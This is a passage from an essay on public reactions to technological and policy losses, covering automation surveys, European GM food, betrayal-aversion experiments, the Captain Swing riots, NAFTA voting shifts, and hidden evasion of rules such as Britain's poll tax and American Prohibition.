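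Magistro and colleagues also asked about eight government policies, including retraining, a basic income, trade restrictions and a tax on automation. The three groups answered almost identically, even though participants' sense of fairness had moved by almost half a point. Retraining was the favourite in every group.

*Automation and Public Policy Preferences* (Ladreit, 2022) found much the same with a different comparison. In a survey, 2,977 Americans read about a food manufacturer laying off a fifth of its workers. Some were told that machines would replace the workers, while others got no explanation. Knowing about the machines did not make the layoffs seem more unfair, and it made people 4 points more likely to agree that firms are justified in replacing workers with robots that do better work at lower cost, up from 36%. Most still preferred the other answer, that there should be limits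 on how many jobs businesses can automate.

Support for policies didn't change here either, perhaps partly because it was already high. Among people who had read only that the workers were losing their jobs, about three quarters favoured retraining and financial help, and 84% thought that firms had a responsibility to help. Ladreit adds that reading about automation made people more worried about American jobs in general but not about their own.

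These results cast some doubt on link 1. People tolerated a very uneven distribution of gains, and their political demands did not change when their judgement of its fairness did. Magistro and colleagues offer a possible explanation from research on trade and inequality, which suggests that people object less to unequal outcomes than to unfair ones, such as those that result from cheating or competition on unequal terms. A firm that buys a better machine has broken no obvious rule, but people might react differently to a firm that trained the machine on its workers' knowledge without asking them.

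Political leaders could also influence how people respond to automation. Magistro and colleagues cite an experiment in which politicised rhetoric about automation led people to see the resulting inequality as unfair, which increased their support for redistribution. Both surveys took place in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and described factory jobs. Accountants or programmers who felt safe at the time may no longer feel that way.

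### Genetically modified food in Europe

Europeans opposed genetically modified (GM) food for years, and surveys can't show whether opposition will last that long. The first large shipments arrived from America in 1996 and contained soya beans that could survive a weedkiller. The beans made weeding easier for farmers and earned money for Monsanto, the American company that developed them, but European shoppers got food that was no cheaper, tastier or healthier. Within a few years supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own-brand products, and between 1998 and 2004 the European Union approved no new GM crops.

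One explanation is that consumers saw no benefit to themselves. If a product offers no benefit, even a tiny risk is reason enough to avoid it. This would explain why Europeans have been much more favourable to medicines made by genetic modification, which have an obvious benefit. It also fits the case of a GM tomato purée that two British supermarket chains began selling in 1996. The cans were clearly labelled and cost less than ordinary purée, and they sold well at first. As in Magistro and colleagues' experiment, a lower price seems to have won people over.

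Then sales of the purée collapsed, though it was still cheap. In 1998 a scientist said on British television that GM potatoes had harmed rats in his laboratory, and the press campaigned against "Frankenstein food". Other scientists heavily criticised the experiment, but many people no longer believed official reassurances about food. In 1996, after years of insisting that beef was safe, the British government had admitted that mad cow disease had probably spread to humans. Fear and distrust explain the timing of the collapse better than the lack of benefit does, because the first GM foods offered consumers as little in 1996 as in 1999. Both probably contributed, since people who distrust the regulator need a better reason to take a risk and most GM food offered them little benefit.

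A less flattering explanation is that Europe restricted GM crops to protect its own trade. American companies dominated GM seeds, so restrictions protected European pesticide makers and kept out some North American grain. The United States, Canada and Argentina complained to the World Trade Organization, which ruled against the EU in 2006. Commercial interests also help to explain why, despite its restrictions, Europe went on importing huge quantities of GM soya to feed its livestock. Its farmers needed the protein and could not grow enough of it. But protectionism doesn't explain why British shoppers stopped buying a cheap GM tomato purée.

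None of these explanations is quite the same as unfairness. A shopper who doesn't buy a GM product because it offers nothing new may not object to Monsanto's profits. Some campaigners did object to those profits, and to corporate control of seeds, but it is hard to tell how many shoppers agreed. The purée's early success suggests that plenty of people didn't mind a company making money from the technology as long as they benefited too.

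The case also complicates the larger argument about durability, because Europeans were rejecting a technology and demanding more control over it. Their hostility helped keep the restrictions in place long after the freeze on approvals ended. In 2015 the EU allowed its members to ban the cultivation of GM crops it had approved as safe, and more than half did.

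## When does loss become a sense of betrayal, and when does it lead to revolt?

Most of the British shoppers who stopped believing official assurances about food in the 1990s had not been harmed by eating beef. They lost confidence because the government had told them it was safe. Other people lose their livelihoods to a new technology and blame nobody. Loss and a sense of betrayal can therefore each occur without the other. This matters for link 1 because it predicts that broken promises, as well as unfair gains, damage an authority's standing.

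Suppose that translators at an agency lose half their income after it buys translation software. If the agency's owners have meanwhile doubled their profits, the translators may feel worse off than the people they compare themselves with, which social scientists call relative deprivation. And if the agency had promised that the software, trained on their old translations, would never replace them, they may feel betrayed. The lost income is the same in every case, and compensation would replace it, but might not satisfy people who think the agency lied to them.

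### Would you rather lose to a person or a lottery?

The economists Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser designed an experiment to separate the risk of betrayal from the risk of losing money. Bohnet and Zeckhauser (2004), in *Trust, risk and betrayal*, offered people in Boston a choice between a certain $10 and a gamble that would pay either $15 or $8. They asked how high the chance of getting $15 would have to be before the person would gamble. Each of the 145 participants took part in only one of three versions:

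| Who or what decided the outcome | What a second player stood to get | Average minimum chance of $15 |
|---|---|---|
| A lottery | There was no second player | 37% |
| A lottery | $15 if the first player got $15, $22 if the first player got $8 | 32% |
| The second player | The same amounts | 54% |

Someone who cared only about the average payout would gamble if the chance of winning was above about 29%. People accepted odds close to that when a lottery decided the outcome, even though losing meant that a stranger got $22. They demanded much better odds when the stranger chose between splitting the money evenly and taking the $22. They seem to have been put off by the prospect of somebody choosing to take advantage of them.

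The difference is large in dollars. A gamble with a 32% chance of $15 and $8 otherwise pays $10.24 on average, and raising the chance to 54% raises the average to $11.78. If every dollar is equally valuable, the participants behaved roughly as though being betrayed felt as bad as losing another $3.35.

*Betrayal Aversion* (Bohnet, Greig and colleagues, 2008) repeated the experiment with 688 students in Brazil, China, Oman, Switzerland and Turkey. Across these countries and the original American sample, people wanted the chance of a good outcome to be 15 percentage points higher when a person decided than when a lottery did. The gap was 25 points in Oman, 22 in the United States, 16 in Turkey and 11 in Switzerland, where it was statistically significant only by a lenient standard. In China and Brazil it was 9 and 8 points, too small to rule out chance in samples of that size.

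Later experiments have given mixed results. *Does betrayal aversion really guide trust decisions towards strangers?* describes two laboratory studies, with 841 participants in total, in which people were more willing to risk their money on a stranger than on a lottery, even though they thought their chances of winning were the same. One possible reason is that people feel uneasy about showing distrust, even towards those they doubt. *How to explain risky choices in trust games* (Fetchenhauer and Dunning, 2011) also notes that an earlier attempt to replicate the Boston result succeeded only in part.

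Researchers also dispute what the original gap measures. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020), in *Social and strategic ambiguity versus betrayal aversion*, argue that researchers should allow for a general dislike of uncertainty about other people, which could make someone cautious even where betrayal is impossible. Bohnet and colleagues argued in 2008 that uncertainty about the real chance should not affect their results, because they asked participants only for the minimum chance they would accept. That is correct for a perfectly rational participant, but real participants may not fully separate the minimum they would accept from what they think the real chance is.

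*What you don't know won't hurt you* varied whether investors could find out that their own partner had betrayed them, while keeping the odds of betrayal the same. Investors put in about a third less when they might find out. This is good evidence that some people will pay to avoid the experience of betrayal, but the conflicting results suggest that the size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up.

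Most of these games also leave out much of what we normally mean by betrayal. Reviewers of *Betrayal is worse than loss during cooperation*, an experiment on choices and brain activity, complained that its task lacked many of betrayal's usual features. In the Boston experiment, the second player was an anonymous stranger who had promised nothing, so taking the $22 was selfish but didn't break a promise.

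### When a protector causes the harm

In five studies published in 2003, Jonathan Koehler and Andrew Gershoff examined something closer to the ordinary meaning of betrayal. They described crimes and product failures to participants, varying whether the person or product responsible was supposed to protect the victim. According to Bohnet and colleagues' summary, people felt worse about betrayals than about equally harmful accidents, and chose harsher hypothetical punishments for them.

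Koehler and Gershoff also asked people to choose between pairs of air bags, smoke alarms or vaccines. One option in each pair gave better protection overall, but carried a 0.01% chance that the device or vaccine would itself cause the harm it was meant to prevent. Most people chose the more dangerous option. When the same small risk came from another source, most chose the safer one. This comparison separates betrayal from loss more cleanly than the money games do because the total danger was the same in both versions, although the choices were hypothetical.

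In *Safety First?*, Koehler and Gershoff ran five more studies to find out what weakens this reaction. People became more willing to choose the safer option when the potential betrayal was a failure to act, and when they were choosing for someone else. This could mislead officials, who choose safety measures for the public and may not share its aversion to betrayal.

There is some evidence that the aversion affects attitudes to real products. *Vaccine Hesitancy and Betrayal Aversion* (2022) used hypothetical scenarios to study 888 Americans in March 2021, during the Covid-19 vaccination campaign. More than a third were averse to betrayal, and this reduced acceptance of vaccines by 8% to 26%, depending on the kind of betrayal.

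Similarly, a technology regulator that demanded companies' secrets in the name of safety and then leaked them might lose more cooperation than the direct damage from the leak would justify. Promises, including AI firms' promises to share their wealth, carry a similar risk, because people who are counting on a promise may resent an outcome they would otherwise have blamed on bad luck.

But avoiding a possible betrayal is different from retaliating after a real one. Most of these experiments measure only whether people who fear betrayal refuse the gamble or the vaccine. Bohnet and colleagues cite workplace research in which employees who thought their employer had broken its obligations sometimes retaliated and, in extreme cases, quit. People who can leave have less reason to revolt.

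### Worse off than whom?

Relative deprivation can arise without any broken promise. The sociologist Samuel Stouffer introduced the idea after studying American soldiers in the Second World War. Pettigrew (2015), in *Samuel Stouffer and Relative Deprivation*, recounts his most famous puzzle, which was that the military police were more satisfied with their slow promotions than men in the air corps were with their fast ones. Stouffer attributed this to soldiers comparing themselves with the people around them. An airman without a promotion knew many others who had one, while a military policeman without a promotion knew few.

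Pettigrew defines relative deprivation in three steps. People compare themselves or their group with others, judge that they are at a disadvantage, and feel angry because they think the disadvantage is unfair. By this definition, the translators would not be relatively deprived if they knew about the owners' profits but thought the owners had earned them.

Such anger is only weakly related to protest. Smith, Pettigrew and colleagues (2012), in *A Meta-Analytic Critique of Relative Deprivation*, combined 210 studies covering 186,073 people. The average correlation between relative deprivation and its supposed effects, which ranged from ill health to protest, was between 0.11 and 0.17, depending on the outcome and how they grouped the results. Even at 0.17, the two share only about 3% of their variation.

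Smith and colleagues blame poor measurement for much of this. Many researchers had asked people whether they were worse off than others without asking whether they resented it. Others had mixed up personal and group grievances. A programmer who resents a better-paid colleague may look for another job, while one who thinks that companies are cheating programmers in general has more reason to join a protest. When Smith and colleagues kept only the better studies, the correlation between grievance and outcome was 0.23 when both were personal or both were collective, and 0.11 when they did not match.

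Anger's role in collective action is less clear than the theory implies. Measures that included people's feelings predicted individual behaviour, such as stealing or taking a second job, much better than measures that recorded only a perceived gap. For collective behaviour, both did about equally well (0.14 and 0.15). Many resentful people do not protest, perhaps because protest also depends on organisation, opportunity and the chance of success.

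Pettigrew thinks sociologists largely gave up on relative deprivation because its early supporters had promised too much about protest. He criticises the political scientist Ted Gurr in particular for measuring it with national economic and political statistics. A country can be very unequal and have many riots even if the rioters are not the people who feel deprived. Historical research calls for the same caution, because researchers often know what happened in a place but not what the people there felt.

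### The Captain Swing riots

English farm workers revolted against the threshing machine in 1830. Until then, many had spent the winter threshing by hand, beating the grain out of the harvested crop with flails. This work provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. The machine, which Andrew Meikle invented in 1786, made each worker about five times as productive if horses drove it and ten times if water did. Farmers bought more of them after 1810, as the machines became cheaper and more reliable.

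The Swing riots began in Kent in August 1830 and were named after "Captain Swing", an imaginary leader whose name appeared on threatening letters to farmers. Over the next two years there were more than 3,000 incidents in 45 counties, including arson, looting, machine-breaking and attacks on the authorities. Rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. The army suppressed the unrest, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, though the government commuted most of them.

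Historians had long blamed the riots on threshing machines, along with poverty, the strained system of poor relief and the loss of common land. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, set out to measure how much the machines mattered. They searched 60 regional newspapers for advertisements that mentioned threshing machines, often because a farm with one was for sale or rent, and added machines recorded in agricultural surveys. They then matched these records with riots in 9,674 English and Welsh parishes.

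Riots occurred in 26.1% of parishes with a recorded machine and 13.6% of parishes without one. Only about 5% of parishes had a recorded machine, so roughly nine out of ten parishes that rioted had none on record. Some of those must have had machines that no newspaper or survey mentioned. Others had different grievances. Still others followed their neighbours' example, since unrest was more common in parishes closer to Elham, the village where the riots started.

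A comparison like this can't show that the machines caused the riots. If farmers avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, the comparison would understate the effect. If machines were most common on large farms with many poorly paid labourers, their poverty might explain the riots instead.

Caprettini and Voth therefore looked for what economists call an instrument, something that influenced where farmers used the machines but had no other influence on riots. They chose heavy, clay-rich soil. Early threshing machines were profitable only for wheat, which British farmers preferred to grow on lighter soil because British clay held water and was hard to work. Parishes with heavier soil therefore tended to have fewer machines, for reasons unrelated to how rebellious their labourers were.

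Parishes with only heavy soil had on average 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than parishes with none. If the soil affected riots only through the machines, each machine led to about 6.4 extra riots (0.218 divided by 0.034). Allowing for differences between regions raises the estimate to 6.6. A simple regression, which compares parishes with more and fewer machines while controlling for features such as population density, gives only 0.35 to 0.39 extra riots per machine.

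Caprettini and Voth give several reasons for the difference. Farmers' caution would make the simple estimate too low, as would any hidden feature of parishes that encouraged machines but discouraged riots. The records also contained large errors, which would weaken the apparent relationship. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but newspapers had carried advertisements for machines in only 36 of them (11%).

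This undercount is also a reason not to take 6.4 literally, because it is the number of riots per recorded machine. If the records included about one machine in nine everywhere, the effect of each machine would be nearer to 0.7 riots (6.4 × 0.11). This rough correction makes the result much easier to believe.

The method also depends on soil having no other influence on riots. Caprettini and Voth found that heavy soil was unrelated to poor relief, population density, the share of people working in farming, and unrest before 1830. These checks support the method but cannot rule out every alternative. A bad wheat harvest, for example, could have hurt wheat-growing parishes whether or not they had machines.

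### Why there, and why in 1830?

Farmers had been buying threshing machines in growing numbers for twenty years before the riots, but parishes with lighter soil did not become more rebellious until 1830. The machines were therefore not enough to cause riots by themselves. They seem to have helped determine where people rioted, while the timing seems to have depended on other events that year, including bad weather, a poor harvest and news of revolutions in France and Belgium.

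Machines were less likely to lead to riots where labourers could find other work. Caprettini and Voth split the parishes by their distance from the nearest of 15 manufacturing centres. In the closer half, the relationship between machines and riots was only a third as strong. They explain this with the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between "exit" (leaving a bad situation) and "voice" (complaining about it). A labourer who lived near a growing industrial town could look for work there.

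The enclosure of common land had the opposite effect. Labourers had often kept a cow or a few sheep on the commons, and enclosure turned that land into private property. In places with more enclosure, the machines had a markedly stronger relationship with riots. (The soil method was too weak to use on these smaller groups, so both comparisons rest on simple regressions and could reflect other differences between the places.)

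Caprettini and Voth treat enclosure as a cause of poverty. A labourer without a cow depended more on winter wages, so losing them hurt more. But enclosure also took away a customary right, often through an Act of Parliament. Families who had lost their commons may have distrusted landowners and magistrates long before the machines came. Either explanation would produce the same pattern in the data.

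The evidence on livelihoods is more direct. In 1834, winter unemployment was 7.6% in places where threshing machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere, while summer unemployment was no higher in places with the machines. Threshing was winter work, so this is what we would expect if machines had replaced threshers. The study measures lost livelihoods, but it has no testimony from the rioters about whether they felt betrayed.

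The Luddites, who broke textile machinery between 1811 and 1816, had clearer grounds for feeling betrayed. The croppers of Yorkshire, who finished woollen cloth by hand, had relied on old laws that restricted machinery and untrained labour in their trade. They asked Parliament to enforce these laws, but it repealed them in 1809. In Nottinghamshire, knitters often smashed the frames of employers who cut pay or made shoddy stockings, but spared those of employers who kept to the trade's customs. This selectiveness suggests that they did not simply hate machines. Yet bread was expensive and war had damaged trade, so poverty and broken custom were again both pushing workers towards revolt.

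Force worked better against the Luddites than against the farm labourers who rioted in the name of Captain Swing. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital offence in 1812 and sent thousands of soldiers, and the textile industry kept mechanising. But after the Swing riots of 1830, many farmers were slow to bring threshing machines back. The historians Eric Hobsbawm and George Rudé judged the labourers the most effective machine-breakers of the century. A lone farmer with a barn full of dry grain was easier to intimidate than a mill owner with guards, and may have gained less from the machine. So a revolt can be suppressed and still change what the owners of a technology do.

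### Fear of automation and the robot vote

Few of the people who rioted in 1830 could vote. Workers who face automation today can usually vote, join a union or retrain, and *The Impact of Fear of Automation* (Golin and Rauh, 2023) tested which of these they would choose. The study asked 4,284 American workers in spring 2022 how likely they were to lose their job to automation, robots or AI within ten years. The average answer was about 35%. Workers who were certain of losing their jobs wanted people to pay about a third of their income in tax, while those with no fear of losing theirs wanted less than 15%.

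Frightened workers may differ from confident ones in many other ways, so Golin and Rauh also ran an experiment. They told half of the participants the average risk for workers in their occupation and compared it with each participant's own estimate. This was bad news for people who had underestimated the average and good news for those who had overestimated it. The figures came from a 2020 survey of workers' own expectations. Golin and Rauh attributed them to expert economists at Oxford for some participants and to people in similar jobs for others, but the attribution made little difference.

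Bad news increased demand for government help. Workers who heard a risk figure at least 50 percentage points higher than their own estimate wanted an average tax rate about 4 percentage points higher and a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) about twice as large. Such big surprises were probably rare, because even workers in food preparation, the broad occupation with the most worried workers, put their risk at only 47% on average. Bad news also made people more likely to say they would join a union, but had no significant effect on their plans to retrain or change occupation.

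Ladreit's participants, by contrast, became more worried about jobs in general but not about their own, and their policy preferences didn't change. Information seems to change political demands more when it concerns a person's own job, so self-interest is a likely motive. The experiment involved no broken promise.

The news may also have had a wider effect on trust. Good news increased people's trust in politicians and their intention to vote in the next presidential election, while bad news reduced their intention to vote. A worker who stops voting has withdrawn from politics, which is very different from rioting. People also reported only their intentions to vote, a few minutes after seeing a number on a screen.

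The political economists Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig compared areas and workers in Western Europe with different exposure to industrial robots, and found that greater exposure increased electoral support for nationalist and radical-right parties. Golin and Rauh report that other studies also find more populist voting where automation has advanced.

The voters may have been revolting against someone other than those who introduced the robots. Golin and Rauh cite work by Wu suggesting that people misattribute job losses from automation to immigrants and foreign workers, and a second study that attributes this confusion to opportunistic politicians. Someone who thinks a foreigner took their job has little reason to feel betrayed by a robot manufacturer, but may still feel betrayed by a government that let the foreigner in. We cannot tell from a vote for a nationalist party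 which of these grievances motivated it.

### The losers from NAFTA

Trade deals are better for studying betrayal, because governments openly choose them and often promise to help the losers. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which took effect in 1994, removed most tariffs between the United States, Canada and Mexico. President Bill Clinton, a Democrat, pushed it through Congress over the objections of many unions and members of his own party. The government also set up a programme to support and retrain workers who lost their jobs to the deal.

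In *Local Economic and Political Effects of Trade Deals* (2024), Jiwon Choi, Ilyana Kuziemko, Ebonya Washington and Gavin Wright compared counties by how many of their jobs in 1990 were in industries vulnerable to NAFTA. The most exposed counties suffered large and lasting job losses compared with other counties, and government payments offset only a small part of the damage. These counties had traditionally voted Democratic, but they turned away from the party in the mid-1990s, and by 2000 most of their votes in House elections went to Republicans.

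The timing of voters' shift between parties offers some support for the betrayal explanation. In a survey that followed the same people from 1992 to 1994, Choi and colleagues also found that opponents of free trade were already moving towards the Republicans while politicians were debating and introducing NAFTA. Most of the job losses came later, so those voters cannot have been reacting only to losses they had already suffered.

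Their choice of the Republicans is also odd, since more Republicans than Democrats in the House had voted for the deal. If these voters cared only about trade policy, they had little to gain by switching. They may have wanted to punish the party they had trusted to protect them.

A less dramatic explanation is that once both parties had leaders who supported free trade, people who had stayed with the Democrats because of trade could vote on other issues instead. Choi and colleagues found that the shift among opponents of free trade was larger for white voters and for people with conservative views on social issues, which fits this explanation well. Voters can leave a party that no longer differs from the other on trade without feeling that it broke a promise. The unfulfilled promise of help cannot explain a shift that began before most people needed that help, though it may have made them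 less willing to return to the party.

To separate the effect of betrayal from that of loss, researchers would need to compare towns that lost similar numbers of jobs, including some where the government promised help and failed to deliver it and others where it promised none. They would also need to ask residents, before and after, whether the government had a right to make such decisions. Neither the riots nor the elections provide that comparison. Koehler and Gershoff kept the danger constant and changed only its source, but their participants chose between hypothetical air bags, so the experiment could not test whether betrayal leads to revolt.

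## How does hidden non-compliance weaken a control regime?

The labourers who smashed threshing machines and the voters who left the Democrats over NAFTA objected openly. Many people who dislike a rule instead fill in the forms, agree with the inspector, and then do as they please. This matters for link 3, the claim that enforcement cannot cheaply replace lost compliance, because officials have to find disobedience before they can punish it.

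### Why people evade instead of protesting

In *Everyday Forms of Resistance*, the political scientist James C. Scott argues that historians pay too much attention to rebellions because rebellions leave manifestos and police reports behind. He studies "everyday resistance", the small, hidden acts by which people with little power refuse what landlords, employers or governments demand.

Scott thinks the choice between hidden and open resistance is mostly tactical. Slave uprisings in the American South always ended in death for the rebels, so slaves usually resisted in less visible ways. Peasants who believe that state land is rightfully theirs may settle on it a few at a time if they expect soldiers, and occupy it openly if they don't. Evasion also needs no leaders or meetings, and it benefits people immediately. Tax evaders keep their money now, while a successful protest might lower everyone's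 taxes next year.

Scott's best example comes from Malaysian villages where he did research. Rice farmers there had traditionally given a tenth of their harvest to Islamic charity, locally and by choice. After 1960 the provincial authorities took over collection and made the payments compulsory. The farmers held no demonstrations and signed no petitions, but in a local sample that Scott thought was probably typical, they handed over less than a fifth of what the law required.

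Most villagers went on giving grain voluntarily to poor relatives, neighbours and religious teachers, which is evidence against greed as the explanation. They complained that landlords, businessmen and officials escaped the official tithe, and that none of the grain came back to help the village's poor. Scott concludes that they resented the unfairness more than the loss of the grain. His evidence is suggestive, though a gift to a neighbour, unlike a payment to the government, may also earn a favour in return.

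Hidden resistance doesn't always weaken those in power. *Everyday forms of resistance in theory and practice*, an appraisal of Scott's work, calls for more research on the outcomes of such resistance, including how it can preserve power relations as well as undermine them. Evasion can make a bad rule bearable, which leaves people with less reason to get rid of it.

### Why officials notice late

The Malaysian farmers left the tithe in place on paper, so nobody could see the problem without comparing harvests with receipts. Officials may also prefer not to look. Scott points out that a government which publicises evasion admits that its policy is unpopular and its authority weak. (Secret weapons programmes and chip smuggling are harder still to detect, because whole governments may help to hide them.)

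Sometimes local officials benefit from the evasion. In Hungary in the early 1950s, the state demanded a share of each farm's produce. By 1954, an estimated 1.3 million acres of farmland were missing from the official records. Local authorities went along with this because a smaller quota was easier to meet. The central government therefore got its information from people who had a reason to mislead it.

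By the time officials do notice, enforcement has become more expensive. Scott observes that widespread evasion lowers each evader's risk of being caught. Suppose a tax office has enough staff to catch 100 evaders a year among 10,000 taxpayers. If 3% of them evade, it catches one evader in three. If 12% evade, it catches one in twelve, and would need four times the staff to restore the old risk.

Hidden non-compliance also changes expectations. Once Malaysian farmers were used to paying very little, collecting the full tithe would have felt like imposing a new tax. Scott thinks the government could have collected more with thousands of prosecutions and heavier penalties, but the extra grain might not have covered the cost. The ruling party also needed the farmers' votes.

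A government that doesn't need votes can use much more force. Around 1930 Soviet peasants were withholding grain, and Stalin responded by forcing them onto collective farms. Scott gives ten million as a conservative estimate of the deaths from the executions, deportations and famine that followed. The state got control of the grain, but farm output suffered badly. In China, by contrast, Scott credits nearly two decades of quiet resistance with helping to force the government to dismantle its collective farms after 1978. So force can replace willing compliance if a government will accept any losses, and link 3 is therefore only the claim that it can't do so without heavy ones.

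### Britain's poll tax

Scott's examples show that hidden resistance can be large, but they reveal little about how it grows or how long it lasts. Hidden resistance to a British tax has been measured much better.

In 1990 Margaret Thatcher's government replaced the local property tax in England and Wales with a flat charge on each adult, known as the poll tax. A millionaire in a mansion owed the same as a cleaner in a rented flat in the same area. There were very few exemptions, though students and unemployed people paid only 20%. Many people thought the tax unfair, and some rioted. In 1993 the government replaced it with a new property tax, the council tax.

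Besley, Jensen and Persson (2019), in *Norms, Enforcement, and Tax Evasion*, followed 346 local councils from 1980 to 2009. They measured evasion as the share of the tax due that a council failed to collect:

| Years | Local tax | Average evasion |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–89 | Old property tax | 2.8% |
| 1990–92 | Poll tax | 10% to 15% |
| 1993–94 | New property tax | 6.3% |

After the poll tax ended, evasion took around ten years to return to its 1980s level. It fell most slowly in the councils where evasion of the poll tax had been highest. Besley and colleagues split the councils at the median level of poll tax evasion. The two groups had similar levels of evasion throughout the 1980s, but the high-evasion group had more than the other for about a decade after the poll tax ended.

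Some people refused to pay the poll tax in open protest rather than covert resistance, and the figures count them together with those who just ignored the bill. The years after 1993 are more revealing because some people still didn't pay, even though the tax they had protested against was gone.

### How evasion outlasts its cause

Besley and colleagues explain the slow recovery with a model of how each taxpayer decides whether to pay. In a slightly simplified form, a person evades if

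x > m + i + v + s

Here x is the tax the person owes, and m is the expected penalty, which is the chance of getting caught multiplied by the punishment. The average person's sense of duty is i, and v is how far above or below that average this person's is. The shame of evading, s, is the reputation the person expects to lose by it.

Shame shrinks as evasion spreads, for two reasons. When almost everyone pays, an evader looks unusually selfish, but when many people evade, an evader looks fairly ordinary. Honest taxpayers also get less credit, because their neighbours can't be sure that someone who hasn't been caught is really paying. (If most people were evading, the first effect could reverse, but no council in the data ever reached 50%.)

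People find out about evasion only after a delay, since audits and court cases take time, so shame this year depends on how many people evaded last year. In the model, the poll tax lowers i because people feel less duty to pay a tax they think unfair. More of them evade, their neighbours notice, and s falls as well. When the government abolishes the tax, i recovers immediately but s does not, because people have just seen many others fail to pay. Evasion drops a little, which restores a little shame and reduces evasion again the next year.

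Some made-up numbers show how this works. Suppose that evasion is normally 3%, that an unfair tax raises it to 12%, and that 70% of the excess persists from each year to the next. The excess in the last year of the unfair tax is 9 percentage points. After t years it is 9 × 0.7ᵗ, so total evasion is 3 + 9 × 0.7ᵗ:

| Years after the unfair tax ends | Evasion in the illustration |
|---|---|
| 0 | 12% |
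| 1 | 9.3% |
| 2 | 7.4% |
| 3 | 6.1% |
| 10 | 3.3% |

The share of a rise in evasion that persists depends on how much people care about their reputation, how quickly shame fades as evasion spreads, and how many people are nearly undecided about paying. If the share reached 100%, evasion would not return to normal by itself. Besley and colleagues assume the share is lower, which fits Britain's eventual recovery.

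Real evasion fell faster at first than in the illustration, averaging 6.3% in the first two years of the new tax compared with about 8.4%, but it took years to fall the last few percentage points. Perhaps most of the people who had refused to pay the poll tax objected only to that tax and began paying again when it ended, while a smaller group had got out of the habit of paying.

Besley and colleagues estimate that small excesses in non-compliance caused by the poll tax added up over a decade to about £5 billion in lost revenue at 2009 prices, or 26% of a full year's council tax. Half of the loss came after the poll tax was abolished, and so fell on the fairer tax that replaced it.

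### Could people just not afford it?

Much of the apparent evasion might have been inability to pay, because a flat tax is hardest on the poor. Evasion was higher where the poll tax bill was higher and in councils with lower average incomes, but the relationship with income disappeared when Besley and colleagues also controlled for housing. Councils with many private renters, who had not paid the old tax directly, had considerably more evasion.

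They then adjusted poll tax evasion for differences in councils' bills, incomes, housing and politics, and divided the councils again by the evasion these factors didn't explain. The group with more unexplained evasion still had significantly more evasion every year from 1993 to 2002. The comparison also controlled for anything that affected a whole region in a given year, such as a local recession.

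This makes it unlikely that poverty explains the whole pattern, but doesn't rule it out. The data cover councils rather than households, and a council with an ordinary average income can contain many people who can't pay. Some households may also have fallen behind on the new tax because they were still paying off debts from the old one.

Weak collection could also explain why evasion fell slowly after 1993. Labour-controlled councils had about 4 percentage points more poll tax evasion, other things being equal, and they may have been reluctant to chase people for a Conservative government's tax. Evasion would then have fallen slowly if these councils had only gradually started collecting properly. But the gap between high-evasion and low-evasion councils persisted even when Besley and colleagues allowed the difference between Labour and other councils to vary from year to year.

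The same councils also collected a tax on business premises, which did not show the same pattern. This is good evidence that they were not simply bad at collecting taxes, although chasing a few thousand firms is a different job from chasing every adult in a town.

A third check is less convincing. Besley and colleagues found that evasion was lower when a council enforced its taxes more strongly, with a correlation of −0.61 within councils over time. They take this as a sign that rising enforcement did not cause the gradual recovery. But we would also expect a negative correlation if councils had slowly tightened collection and evasion had fallen as a result.

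People might have gone on evading because they had learned how little happened to those who didn't pay, which would have made them less afraid rather than less ashamed. This is the hardest explanation to exclude. *Norms of tax compliance* (Besley, Jensen and Persson, 2015) calls it implausible that people expected lax enforcement of the new tax, but nobody measured their expectations. Nobody measured their sense of duty either, so the claim that unfairness reduced it is an interpretation of the figures, though a reasonable one.

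### What enforcement could recover

The 2015 summary also reports a more direct test of link 3. Councils run by a single party enforced taxes much more forcefully than coalitions did, and close elections often decided which kind of government a council got. Besley and colleagues could therefore compare the effects of similar changes in enforcement in different places. Tougher enforcement reduced evasion less in councils where more people had evaded the poll tax, even though those councils needed it most.

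The model predicts this result, since a threat works better when shame reinforces it. Overstretched staff would make the problem worse, because both the shame and the chance of getting caught would fall.

Councils still collected at least 85% of the poll tax on average, even in its worst year. Besley and colleagues conclude that the British system was robust enough to survive a short shock. They also say that mass evasion led the government to restore a property tax, but riots and voter anger also pushed it to do so. The poll tax therefore supports the claim that lost compliance is slow and expensive to recover more strongly than the claim that evasion alone can bring down a policy.

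### Prohibition: a rule that people had voted for

People might evade a rule less if they had agreed to it. American Prohibition is a useful test because it began with a great deal of public support. Voters in many states had already approved their own bans by 1919, when the states ratified the Eighteenth Amendment, which banned the manufacture, transport and sale of "intoxicating" drinks.

Many voters who supported Prohibition had consented to closing the saloons but got a ban on almost every alcoholic drink. Congress defined "intoxicating" only after the Eighteenth Amendment was ratified, when the Volstead Act set the limit at 0.5% alcohol. Brewers had expected ordinary beer to stay legal. Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?*, an essay that the historian J. S. Blocker first published in 2006, describes "drinking drys", who wanted to control other people's drinking but saw nothing wrong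 with their own.

President Hoover later appointed the Wickersham Commission to find out what had gone wrong. Its *Report on the Enforcement of the Prohibition Laws of the United States* (1931) found that people who favoured moderate drinking had joined forces with those who favoured none, because both groups hated the saloon. The moderates had consented to closing the saloons but not to the rest of the law. Once the saloons had closed, many of them went along with the law for a while, then ignored it or became openly hostile.

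Officials were slow to realise this. At first lawbreakers were cautious and inexperienced, which encouraged the belief that a federal law would largely enforce itself. Violations increased sharply after 1921. According to the commission, nobody made a thorough study of the difficulties until the public already thought the law was futile.

The federal government had counted on the states to do most of the policing of Prohibition, but some refused. Ballotpedia's *Massachusetts Question 4, Enforcement of Federal Prohibition Referendum (1922)* records that Massachusetts voters rejected a state enforcement law by 57% to 43%. A list by Beienburg shows that New York repealed its own enforcement law in 1923 and that Maryland never passed one. Without having to defy the Constitution, both states left enforcement to federal agents, who could not do it all.

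When agents enforced Prohibition aggressively, they often made it less popular. The Wickersham Commission blamed unlawful searches, shootings and poorly chosen agents for turning law-abiding citizens against it. This is a further problem for link 3, because enforcement meant to make up for a lack of legitimacy can reduce legitimacy further.

### How much did Prohibition reduce drinking?

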